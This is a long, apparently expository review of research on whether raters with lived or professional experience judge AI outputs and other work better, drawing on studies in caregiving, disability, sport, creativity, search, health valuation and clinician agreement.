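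The details of a rater's experience may affect their ratings. The ten parents whose sons had more severe forms of hypospadias gave DeepSeek a median of 3, compared with 4 from the other 26, perhaps because an answer that suits an ordinary case is less useful for a complicated one. But the researchers tested many such differences, and this one only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so it could easily be chance. The specialists' results are slightly stronger evidence that experience matters. Junior specialists gave Gemini-2.5-Pro a median of 4 and OpenEvidence a median of 2, while senior specialists gave them 5 and 1. More experience seems to have made the specialists more decisive about the best and worst answers.

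### Care and household tasks

None of these three studies had carers and people without caring experience judge the same AI answers, which would be the most direct test of whether inexperience matters. Ni and colleagues compared answers rather than groups of raters, Goel and colleagues did not know which raters had cared for anyone, and Kang and colleagues included no parents of healthy children. All three studies also concern illness, and none includes parents judging a childcare schedule or people who run a household judging a budget or a week of meals.

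The collection that Goel and colleagues released has the closest material. By their count, 7.6% of the messages, or about 380, were mainly about sleep, night-time care and daily routines, and another 5.6% were about communication, finances and safety. A study of plans like those in the care example could reasonably start with replies to these messages.

Results from dementia care might not carry over to housework, because nearly every adult has done some housework. If a company asked raters whether they had managed a household budget, most would say yes, including people who had only budgeted for themselves. That experience may not help much in judging a budget for a family of five with one wage. To find useful raters, the company would need narrower questions, such as whether they had supported children on an income that sometimes ran out before the end of the month. This is speculation,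 but it fits the hint from the parents of boys with severe hypospadias that general experience of a situation may not be enough.

### Disabled and non-disabled raters

Researchers who study offensive language have come closer to isolating the effect of lived experience. The Chicago community members and social-work students in the 2019 study by Patton and colleagues differed in both background and training. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) made a simpler comparison between 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people, all recruited through Prolific.

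The researchers assembled 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not ableist. By their definition, ableist comments demeaned disabled people or made prejudiced assumptions about them. Participants read definitions of ableism and toxicity, then each rated up to ten comments for both on a ten-point scale.

| Type of comment | Rated for | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
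|---|---|---|---|
| Ableist | Ableism | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Ableist | Toxicity | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Not ableist | Ableism | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| Not ableist | Toxicity | 2.55 | 2.44 |

Disabled raters distinguished more sharply between ableist and non-ableist comments. Their ableism ratings for the two kinds of comment differed by 4.92 points, compared with 3.94 for non-disabled raters. The two groups hardly differed on the non-ableist comments, so disabled raters were not simply giving everything higher scores.

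In the rater model from the theory section, this looks like lower sensitivity to quality, which more labels can make up for. These averages show no sign of a bias strong enough to reverse the non-disabled raters' judgement. A developer who only needed to know which of two comments was more ableist could usually rely on a panel of non-disabled raters if one of the comments was harmless.

However, averages can hide individual comments on which the groups disagree completely. These are most likely to be remarks that sound kind. Nearly two thirds of the ableist comments contained no open hostility, and some were worded as compliments. One comment told someone to consider autism a gift because it makes people smart. Disabled participants gave it an average toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. If most non-disabled people also took such remarks as compliments, they would share GPT-4's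 bias.

Two features of the study affect the size of the gap, in opposite directions. Phutane and colleagues found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive, which made disabled participants more likely to object to them too. But the disabled participants had a wide range of disabilities. Of the 170 disabled people who took part in the rating or in a follow-up study, 58% reported psychological conditions, 32% were blind or had low vision and 15% were deaf or hard of hearing. Participants rated comments from the whole collection, so someone with ADHD could be judging a remark about blindness without any experience of it. Matching people to comments more closely might have widened the gap.

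The participants' explanations show more clearly what lived experience contributes. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light. Anthropic's Claude responded with a general statement about misunderstanding disability, while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people still have some sight. A rater who did not know this could agree that the comment was rude without realising it was also false.

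In the follow-up study, 40 disabled people read AI explanations of why comments were ableist. They often found the explanations generic, clinical or condescending, and wanted more warmth and more examples from real life. But they had no overall favourite among the four models. Preference data in particular can hide complaints like these, because when a rater has to choose between two explanations, the label will record a winner even if the rater disliked both for the same reason.

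*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 110 disabled people marked up short stories about characters with the same kind of disability as their own. They identified ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested new wording. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these notes with GPT-4o's. They agreed with both about equally but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and more accessible in style. They still valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human notes.

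The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Smith and colleagues told the annotators to write objectively, "like a spell checker would", in under 300 characters and without personal anecdotes. This ruled out much of what participants in Phutane and colleagues' study had wanted more of. The notes also came from several people, so unsurprisingly, a single AI model sounded more consistent.

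Even so, the result suggests that raters with lived experience shouldn't be expected to ignore presentation. The rater model predicts this, because when two answers are equally good, the quality term drops out and surface appeal decides the choice, however sensitive the rater is to quality. The readers here agreed with both sets of notes about equally, so style decided their choices. A model trained on those choices would learn mainly about style, even though every label came from someone with relevant experience.

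### People judging advice about their own past

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) matched raters to cases based on the raters' own histories. They recruited 180 people who had been suicidal or harmed themselves, had lived with a violent partner, or had misused alcohol or drugs. Each person filled in a detailed questionnaire about what had happened. The researchers turned the answers into short, anonymous case descriptions, written as if the person were asking for help now, and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models assessed the risk, recommended immediate action, wrote a supportive message and proposed follow-up questions.

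Later, 111 of these people read the description of their own case and one model's response to it. While 86.5% agreed with the actions the model recommended, only 70.6% thought the response would have made them feel understood. Some called the responses generic or robotic. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 16% agreed with the advice but didn't think they would have felt understood. A single rating of the response would have combined these two opinions.

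The people in this study were the best judges of whether they would have felt understood, but they may not have been good judges of the recommended actions. Among those who had sought help at the time, 86.5% said the recommendations were consistent with what they had done or been advised to do. Some may have approved of the advice because it was familiar. Someone who had received poor advice and later realized it was poor might have rated the same recommendation differently.

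Vowels and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study cannot show whether people without these experiences would have given different ratings. Inexperienced raters might have predicted these participants' feelings fairly well, since in the study of emotional support described earlier, the crowd often came closer than the experts to the ratings of the people who had shared their problems.

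Participants also gave the case descriptions an average of only 3.16 out of 5 for accuracy. Many were judging a response to a story that only partly resembled their own, and they might have liked a response to a more accurate account better. They showed no significant preference between GPT-4 and Claude, but each person saw only one model, and each combination of model and type of risk had on average fewer than 20 people, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

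For safety reasons, the researchers excluded anyone who was still in the situation they described. People who have left a violent partner may judge advice about leaving differently from people who still live with one. Like raters who give hindsight feedback, the participants knew how things had turned out, but they had never followed the AI's advice, so they could not know whether it would have helped.

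## Studies of judges in sport, creative work, search and health

Most carers have done the work, watched others do it and talked about it, so it is hard to tell from studies of carers which of these helps someone judge advice. Researchers in other fields have separated these kinds of experience. For example, sports journalists may watch basketball for a living without playing it, and some gymnastics judges cannot perform the skills they score.

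### Playing basketball and watching it

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) compared ten elite players, ten novices and ten expert watchers. The watchers were five coaches and five sports journalists who did not play but saw as much basketball as the players. Everyone watched films of free shots and said whether the ball would go in, or that they did not know. Each film stopped at one of ten points between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds in, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds.

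The last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players were clearly more accurate than the watchers, who were hardly more accurate than the novices. Much of the players' advantage came before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they were probably reading the shooter's body movements.

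Years of watching may have made the watchers more willing to answer but not much more accurate. They gave more wrong answers than the novices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). They also tended to answer earlier in the shot, when they had less information.

Many preference raters cannot answer "don't know". If everyone in this experiment had tossed a coin when unsure, the players would have been right about 81% of the time, the watchers 63% and the novices 65%, and the data would not have shown the novices' caution.

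The gap is probably not the same size for written answers, because a rater has minutes, rather than a fraction of a second, to read a care plan and reason about it. Elite players may also have been unusually good at reading movement before they trained. The study doesn't refute Collins's claim that people can acquire a practitioner's judgement by talking to practitioners, since few people would try to learn to predict a shot that way. It does give developers a reason to ask raters what they have done rather than how familiar they are with a subject, because someone whose sister looked after their mother might honestly say they know dementia care well without having done any of it.

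### Gymnastics judges

Gymnastics judges are trained to apply set rules, which may make up for being unable to perform the skill themselves, but the evidence is mixed. In one video test, 58 judges scored 31 gymnasts on the balance beam, and those who could perform the skill judged it better. *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, 2018), in which 35 judges scored 21 gymnasts on the vault, found that being able to perform the skill made no difference to accuracy, though judges with a higher licence did better.

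The vault study had only 35 judges, though. If about half of them could do the skill, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Pizzera and colleagues also tracked where the judges looked. Those with a higher licence looked at the gymnast more often, especially at the head and arms and during the landing. Judges who could do the vault had similar habits but looked more at the feet. Both judging practice and experience of the skill seem to affect where judges look, though only judging practice improved scores here.

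Untrained people may attend to different things than trained judges do. When 23 judges and 23 laypeople scored handsprings on the vault, the laypeople's scores depended on the form of the movement as it unfolded, while the judges' scores depended more on features at particular moments. The laypeople also gave lower scores on average.

These results suggest that a good rubric and practice in using it could replace some first-hand experience when people rate AI outputs. This seems most plausible where experts can already list the common faults. For example, a rubric for household budgets could include a check for annual bills. It is harder to write one for a week of caring for a mother who may refuse to get dressed, because the right response depends on the family.

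### Poems and stories

Creativity researchers often use the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works, using their own ideas of what is creative rather than a rubric. Their shared judgement serves as the standard because there is no other measure of creativity to check it against.

Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried using non-experts as judges. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports how 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, and individual non-experts also agreed poorly with one another.

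Random error cannot explain most of this gap, because it largely averages out over 106 people. Even if a single non-expert's ICC was only 0.1, the average of 106 such raters would have an ICC of 0.92. If the experts' average had an ICC of 0.8, two groups looking for exactly the same qualities would have produced a correlation of about

√(0.92 × 0.8) = 0.86

The actual figure was far lower, so the non-experts as a group were probably looking for something else.

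Novices came closer to the experts on short stories. The two groups' ratings of a set of student stories had a correlation of 0.71, and their average scores differed only slightly. The experts were again far more consistent.

It is possible to estimate what these correlations would mean for preference labels. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that they put a random pair of works in the same order is

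0.5 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the correlation. For the stories, this gives 75%. For the poems it gives 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss. Most people read more stories than poems, which might explain the difference, but the researchers used different raters and works, so there are other possibilities.

Gifted student writers did better, and their ratings of creative writing correlated strongly with those of experts. The students had experience of writing but not the experts' professional standing, so the result is some evidence that doing the work helps people judge it. However, their talent may also have helped.

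The poetry result fits the earlier comparison of trained writers and general readers, who disagreed about AI imitations of famous authors. It probably applies when users want work that specialists would admire. It is less relevant to a birthday poem for an aunt, because the poem has to please her and she may share the non-experts' taste.

### Search results

People who test search engines have faced a similar problem for decades. They need to know which pages are relevant to a query, but the person who wrote the query is often unavailable to judge hundreds of results. Judges also often disagree. Voorhees found only 32.8% agreement between the official judges of a large search evaluation and a new set of judges, but concluded that the disagreement had little effect on which search systems scored better.

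A weakness that judges share can reverse the ranking of two search systems, even when random errors would not. Suppose 60% of the pages that system A returns are relevant, compared with 50% for system B. A careless judge who gets one page in five wrong, at random, would mark 56% of A's pages and 50% of B's as relevant. The gap is smaller, but A still wins. Now suppose another judge recognises every relevant page but also accepts irrelevant pages that repeat the words of the query. If such pages make up 15% of B's results and none of A's, this judge would give B a score of 65% and A a score of 60%. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not correct the order.

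Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, examined whether the judge's background affects the outcome. They used searches from staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and compared three kinds of judge:

- "Gold" judges had written the query and were experts in the task behind it.
- "Silver" judges were experts in the task but had not written the query.
- "Bronze" judges had done neither.

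The three groups agreed little about which pages were relevant, but the search systems' scores and rankings changed only slightly, though consistently, from one group to another. Bailey and colleagues concluded that gold judges were preferable, but that bronze judges might be able to replace the others if researchers compared systems carefully.

The design separates experience of a task from being the person who made the request, two things people often confuse when they discuss matching raters to tasks. In the care example, the gold judge would be the parent who asked for the plan, the silver judge another carer, and the bronze judge someone who had never cared for anyone. Most proposals to hire carers as raters would replace bronze judges with silver ones, who still could not know everything the parent knows, such as which neighbour has a key.

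The findings on search are fairly reassuring for a company that wants to know which of two AI models is better overall, but less reassuring about training. The search systems had not learned from the bronze judges' decisions, so they had no tendency to return pages that would fool those judges in particular. A language model trained on raters' choices can learn to give answers that fool those raters, and small but consistent differences between groups of raters could then grow. A reader can also usually tell what a web page is about, whereas judging a care plan requires predicting what will happen.

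### Living with an illness

Health economists have to decide how bad different illnesses are, and patients and the general public often rate the same illness differently. Economists usually value a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One method is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers six gives the condition a value of 0.6.

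In 1978, Sackett and Torrance reported that members of the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. On this scale, ten years on dialysis were worth 3.9 healthy years to the public and 5.6 to the patients. People imagining dialysis may think mainly about the hours attached to a machine and forget that they would still have friends, meals and television. They may also underestimate how much they would get used to it.

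This gap varies in size. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference overall between patients and the public. In 2010, Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave somewhat higher values than the public, but only when asked in certain ways.

The patients know what the condition is like, but they are not necessarily right, because they may have forgotten what full health was like or may mean something different by a good life. What people learn from experience can also fade. In 2006, Smith and colleagues reported that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, gave life with one a lower value than people who still had one. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so a company that recruited "people with experience of a colostomy" would get different answers depending on whether the recruits still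 had one.

Whose values should count also depends on the decision. In England, the body that recommends treatments for the National Health Service generally uses the public's values, partly because the public pays. A patient deciding about their own treatment has little reason to defer to the public.

For AI outputs, the disagreement matters mainly when an answer conveys how bad a situation is. A healthy rater might prefer a reply that presents starting dialysis as a catastrophe, while a patient might find that reply needlessly bleak. The disagreement matters much less for a question about how to store dialysis supplies.

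Even people who know a patient well can misjudge what that patient would want. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would accept in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates, the relatives or others who might have to decide for them, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had previously discussed the patient's wishes.

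Preference raters have a similar task when they are told to infer what a user wants, except that they have never met the user. They could still be right at least 68% of the time, because many requests have answers that nearly everyone would prefer, whereas the studies concerned decisions on which people differ, often about life-sustaining treatment. But when a request depends on personal values, such as how much a parent should give up to look after their own mother, a rater who has cared for their mother may not be much better at guessing what someone else would choose.

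### When experts misjudge beginners

First-hand experience can also make some judgements worse. In 1999, Pamela Hinds published experiments on what she called the curse of expertise. OpenSesame, a company that sells workplace training, describes one experiment in which people predicted how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time.

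Hinds compared how well experts, people with some experience and novices predicted how long beginners would take to do a task. Those with some experience seemed to make the best predictions. In a second study, she gave people different amounts of experience with a task, and again those with more experience predicted beginners' times less well. Techniques meant to correct the experts' underestimates did not help much.

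*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2023) reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate. Earlier research had found that warning people about this bias does not reduce it.

The phone experiment is close to one part of judging a care plan. Suppose a plan allows twenty minutes to get the mother washed and dressed. A daughter who has done this every morning for three years may need only that long and see nothing wrong. Someone doing it for the first time might need an hour. If the person who asked for the plan is new to caring, a rater who started caring three months ago may judge this step better than one with ten years of experience.

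However, raters have to judge more than how quickly a beginner could do the task. Hinds did not test whether her experts could tell good instructions from bad ones, and they might have spotted a wrong step that novices missed. A very experienced carer may be too optimistic about the twenty minutes but notice that the plan doesn't cover what to do if the mother refuses to wash. A complete beginner might miss both problems.

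### Judging people who struggle with a hardship one has survived

Many people ask AI models for help when they are not coping. Raters who have been through similar difficulties may favour kinder replies, since experience often increases sympathy. In a 1996 study by Batson and colleagues, people who had had acne when they were younger felt more empathy for a teenager with acne than people who had not.

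But Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that this sympathy may disappear when the other person fails to cope. They argue that people who have survived a hardship remember getting through it but can no longer feel how hard it was, so someone else's failure seems less excusable.

The researchers tested this in four situations. Swimmers at a charity-style plunge into icy water read about a man who backed out at the last moment. Students read about an employee who became too tired to finish a memory test. Some had taken the same exhausting test a week earlier, some were in the middle of it and some had never taken it. In the other two studies, people with different histories read about an unemployed man who began selling drugs, and about a bullied teenager who either kept coping or attacked the bullies and other students.

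| Situation | What people rated | Never been through it | Going through it | Been through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy plunge, backed out | Compassion (1 to 7) | 4.60 | – | 3.54 |
| Memory test, gave up | Competence (0 to 100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Unemployment, sold drugs | Compassion (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Bullying, became violent | Compassion (1 to 7) | 5.43 | – | 4.89 |
| Bullying, kept coping | Compassion (1 to 7) | 5.68 | – | 5.98 |

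In every case of failure, people who had been through the hardship gave the lowest ratings. In the unemployment study, they also considered unemployment easier to overcome than the other groups did, which fits the explanation. When the teenager kept coping, people who had been bullied evaluated the teenager more favourably overall than people who had not. They were also more compassionate, though that difference was not quite significant. Having been bullied made no clear difference when the teenager's violence came from grief over a dead sibling, so the harshness seems to have been specific to the hardship people had survived themselves.

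The evidence that experienced people are harsher than inexperienced ones is weaker than the table may suggest. In the memory-test and unemployment studies, Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had been through the hardship with two other groups combined, those who never had and those still going through it. Those still going through it were the most lenient. If the groups were of equal size, comparing only people who had been through it with people who never had would give p-values of about 0.12 for competence in the memory test and 0.07 for compassion in the unemployment study, neither of which is significant by the usual standard.

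The other two studies compared those groups directly and found significant differences, but both have complications. At the icy plunge, people in the "never" group answered while waiting for their turn, when they may have been nervous, and the others answered up to a week afterwards. In the bullying study, people's groups depended on their own histories, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The difference in that study was also moderate. About 62% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had never been bullied would show more compassion for the violent teenager than a randomly chosen person who had been bullied.

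The closest AI case would be a message from a carer who has shouted at their mother and says they can't go on. One reply might say that this happens to many carers and help them find someone to take over for a weekend, while another might tell them to be more patient and suggest a stricter routine. Former carers could prefer the second reply more often than people who are still caring or have never cared for anyone. But they might also know from experience that the stricter routine would fail. Ruttan and colleagues asked how people felt about someone who had failed, not which advice would help, and their examples included selling drugs and injuring classmates, which are far more blameworthy than shouting once after a sleepless night.

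Few people seem to expect this effect. In a fifth study, 112 people read about the violent teenager and chose which of two teachers he should ask for a lighter punishment. All but 13 chose the teacher who had overcome bullying over the one who had never experienced it. A developer who hired former carers to make a model gentler with people who are struggling would be making the same assumption. To check it, the developer would need to compare the former carers' choices with those of current carers and of people who had never cared for anyone.

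## Disagreement among raters who do have the experience

Hiring raters with relevant experience makes most sense if they would mostly choose the same answer. If they often disagree, a developer who replaces inexperienced raters with carers or clinicians still has to decide whose choices to train on. Most of the evidence on how often experienced people agree comes from professionals.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

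In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI replies to 90 messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 replies. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

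| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
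| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every figure for a single psychiatrist is below that.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous situations. Scores were 0.598 points from their average on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602. ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The psychiatrists disagreed a lot on every topic, and the gap between suicide and ADHD, though statistically significant, is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

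The three psychiatrists were furthest apart on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI model. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a model cannot know a user's culture or whom they can turn to. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three held different but defensible clinical outlooks, and that more training would not have removed the disagreement.

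The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement, though. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. A reply with no disclaimer that sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits neither. C may have been scoring the missing disclaimer, and A the recommendation. Asking about each separately might have removed much of the disagreement, although A and C would still have differed over how much a disclaimer matters.

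The rubric also complicates the paper's account of C as the strictest of the three raters. A 5 on the scales for severity and likelihood of harm means no harm, and C gave the highest average scores on both (4.73 and 4.78). If C followed the rubric, C thought the replies were safer than the other two did. Jafari and colleagues interpret the scores as C seeing the most harm.

The negative alpha means that scores for the same reply differed more than scores picked at random from the whole collection would. The psychiatrists need not have ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater preferred any reply to any other. Differences in strictness also lower the kind of ICC in the table, but they cancel out when a rater compares two replies, so the psychiatrists might have agreed better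 on preference labels than on scores. But in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, C would have given both replies a 2 for boundaries and would have had to choose between them on some other basis. Jafari and colleagues have released the scores, which cover 540 pairs of replies to the same message, so somebody could check whether preferences would have agreed better.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of outlook can't be separated from other differences between the psychiatrists. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every reply only once, so their consistency is unknown. They also judged single replies to invented messages, whereas psychiatrists normally ask questions before deciding what someone needs. The results show that experts can disagree badly, but they don't show how often this happens.

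### Where experts agree more

Clinicians can agree about suicide when the questions are specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians judged each conversation, using a 30-item form about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same verdict in 74.7% of judgements. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and the researchers gave them feedback on their agreement between batches, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared workplace. Still, 0.77 is much higher than the psychiatrists' figures.

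Many other studies report agreement as a percentage, and James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that scores on different measures of agreement are not always comparable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable. That range would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%.

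The largest body of data comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two judges, and the judges were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. (OpenAI's figures, calculated differently, range from 55% to 75%.) Because physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time, chance would produce about 65% agreement, so the kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.36.

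Professionals in other fields do about as well. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each grader's verdict counted as 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders was

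1 − |verdict 1 − verdict 2|

When one grader called a tie and another picked a winner, the pair counted as half agreeing. Average agreement was 70.8%, compared with the 56% expected if graders had chosen randomly among the three verdicts. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so professionals comparing current outputs may well agree less.

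Graders agree almost perfectly when they only have to check facts. *MKA* (2026), a newer test of professional tasks, applied GDPval's measure of agreement to pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value was within a set tolerance, and found that human experts agreed 99.8% of the time. The researchers had selected criteria about facts, quantities and structure, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the same experts would have preferred the same piece of work.

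Experts also need a shared standard. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases each wrote their own rubrics, without agreeing on what an answer should contain. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

Raters also seem to disagree more when information is missing. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the figure was 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. When a message leaves something out, each rater has to fill the gap. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues described having to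 picture the user and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do". But these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Whether experts seem to agree more on facts than on values can depend on how agreement is measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists judge comments from reviews of research papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 59.9% on how significant it was. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same for both, at 0.28 and 0.31, because the scientists considered most comments correct and so would often have agreed on correctness by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one answer being very common, gives 0.82 and 0.44.

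### Telling ignorance from a difference of view

When two experienced raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake or not know a relevant fact, or they may want different things. A developer can learn a lot by showing raters the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, or 58.6% when their original preference had been slight. Experts can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at the same breast biopsy repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous.

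A rater's consistency limits how much agreement anyone should expect. If a rater picks the answer they really favour with probability *p*, they will repeat their choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a *p* of 80%. Two such raters with exactly the same views would agree with each other only 68% of the time, so 68% agreement would be no evidence that their views differ. If each rater instead repeats their own choices 95% of the time but the two still agree only 68% of the time, they must favour different answers on about 30% of pairs.

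*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found something like this second pattern. Raters judged how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and agreed weakly with one another (alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity). When they saw the same pair much later in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, but it suggests that each rater had a stable idea of similarity and that these ideas differed between raters. If the delay is very long, raters may learn in the meantime. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored images twice, six months apart, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, and the researchers suspected that this person's judgement had become more refined.

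Developers can rarely apply this check to existing data. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the same person seldom rates the same output twice in widely used preference datasets, which makes it hard to detect answers from people with no real opinion, known as non-attitudes.

A rater can repeat the same mistake every time, so the developer should check who disagrees with whom. If disagreement comes from inexperience, experienced raters should agree with one another more than inexperienced raters do. If experienced raters still disagree along lines of profession, culture or type of experience, a difference of outlook becomes more likely. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed an effect.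 A group can share knowledge as well as values. For example, carers from one town may all reject a plan because they know that the local day centre closes on Fridays.

Asking raters for their reasons can help separate the two, as it did with psychiatrist C, whose low scores turned out to follow a rule about disclaimers. A short checklist is probably not enough. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters gave a reason for each choice, such as "more helpful" or "more accurate", and the link between their reasons and whether they agreed was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Raters can tick "more helpful" for opposite reasons, and they may make up an explanation after choosing on instinct.

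The most direct check is to give a rater the fact they seem to lack and see whether their choice changes. This needs a comparison group, because people also change their minds just from looking again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts again, and the correlation between their scores rose from a very low level to 0.678. If a developer had given them a new fact in between, the developer might have attributed the whole improvement to that fact. Half the raters should therefore see the same pair of outputs again with the fact and half without it.

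### Two carers and two plans

Suppose two people who have each looked after a parent with dementia compare the care plans from the earlier example. Ruth chooses the tidy plan, which fills every hour, and Daniel chooses the plainer one, which leaves two afternoons empty. Two weeks later the developer shows them the same pair mixed in with others, with the two plans in reverse order, and both make the same choice. One repeat is weak evidence, but consistent choices over twenty similar pairs would make carelessness an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

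When asked for reasons, Ruth explains that her mother became frightened whenever a visit was moved. Daniel says his mother often refused to get dressed, so any plan without spare time had failed by Tuesday. Both have relevant experience, but each assumed that the mother in the example was like their own. The developer then adds that this mother gets upset when visits move but rarely refuses help. If Daniel now switches to the tidy plan, he had disagreed with Ruth because the request left out that detail, not because he was ignorant about care or had different priorities.

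If he does not switch, the developer can ask both carers to predict how the week would go under each plan. Ruth might expect one missed school pick-up under the tidy plan, while Daniel expects four. That is a disagreement about a fact, and a trial with real families could help to settle it. But they might make the same predictions, for example that under the tidy plan the mother would be calmer and the working parent would lose an hour's sleep a night. If Ruth still thinks the calm is worth the lost sleep and Daniel does not, their values differ, and more experience may not make them agree.

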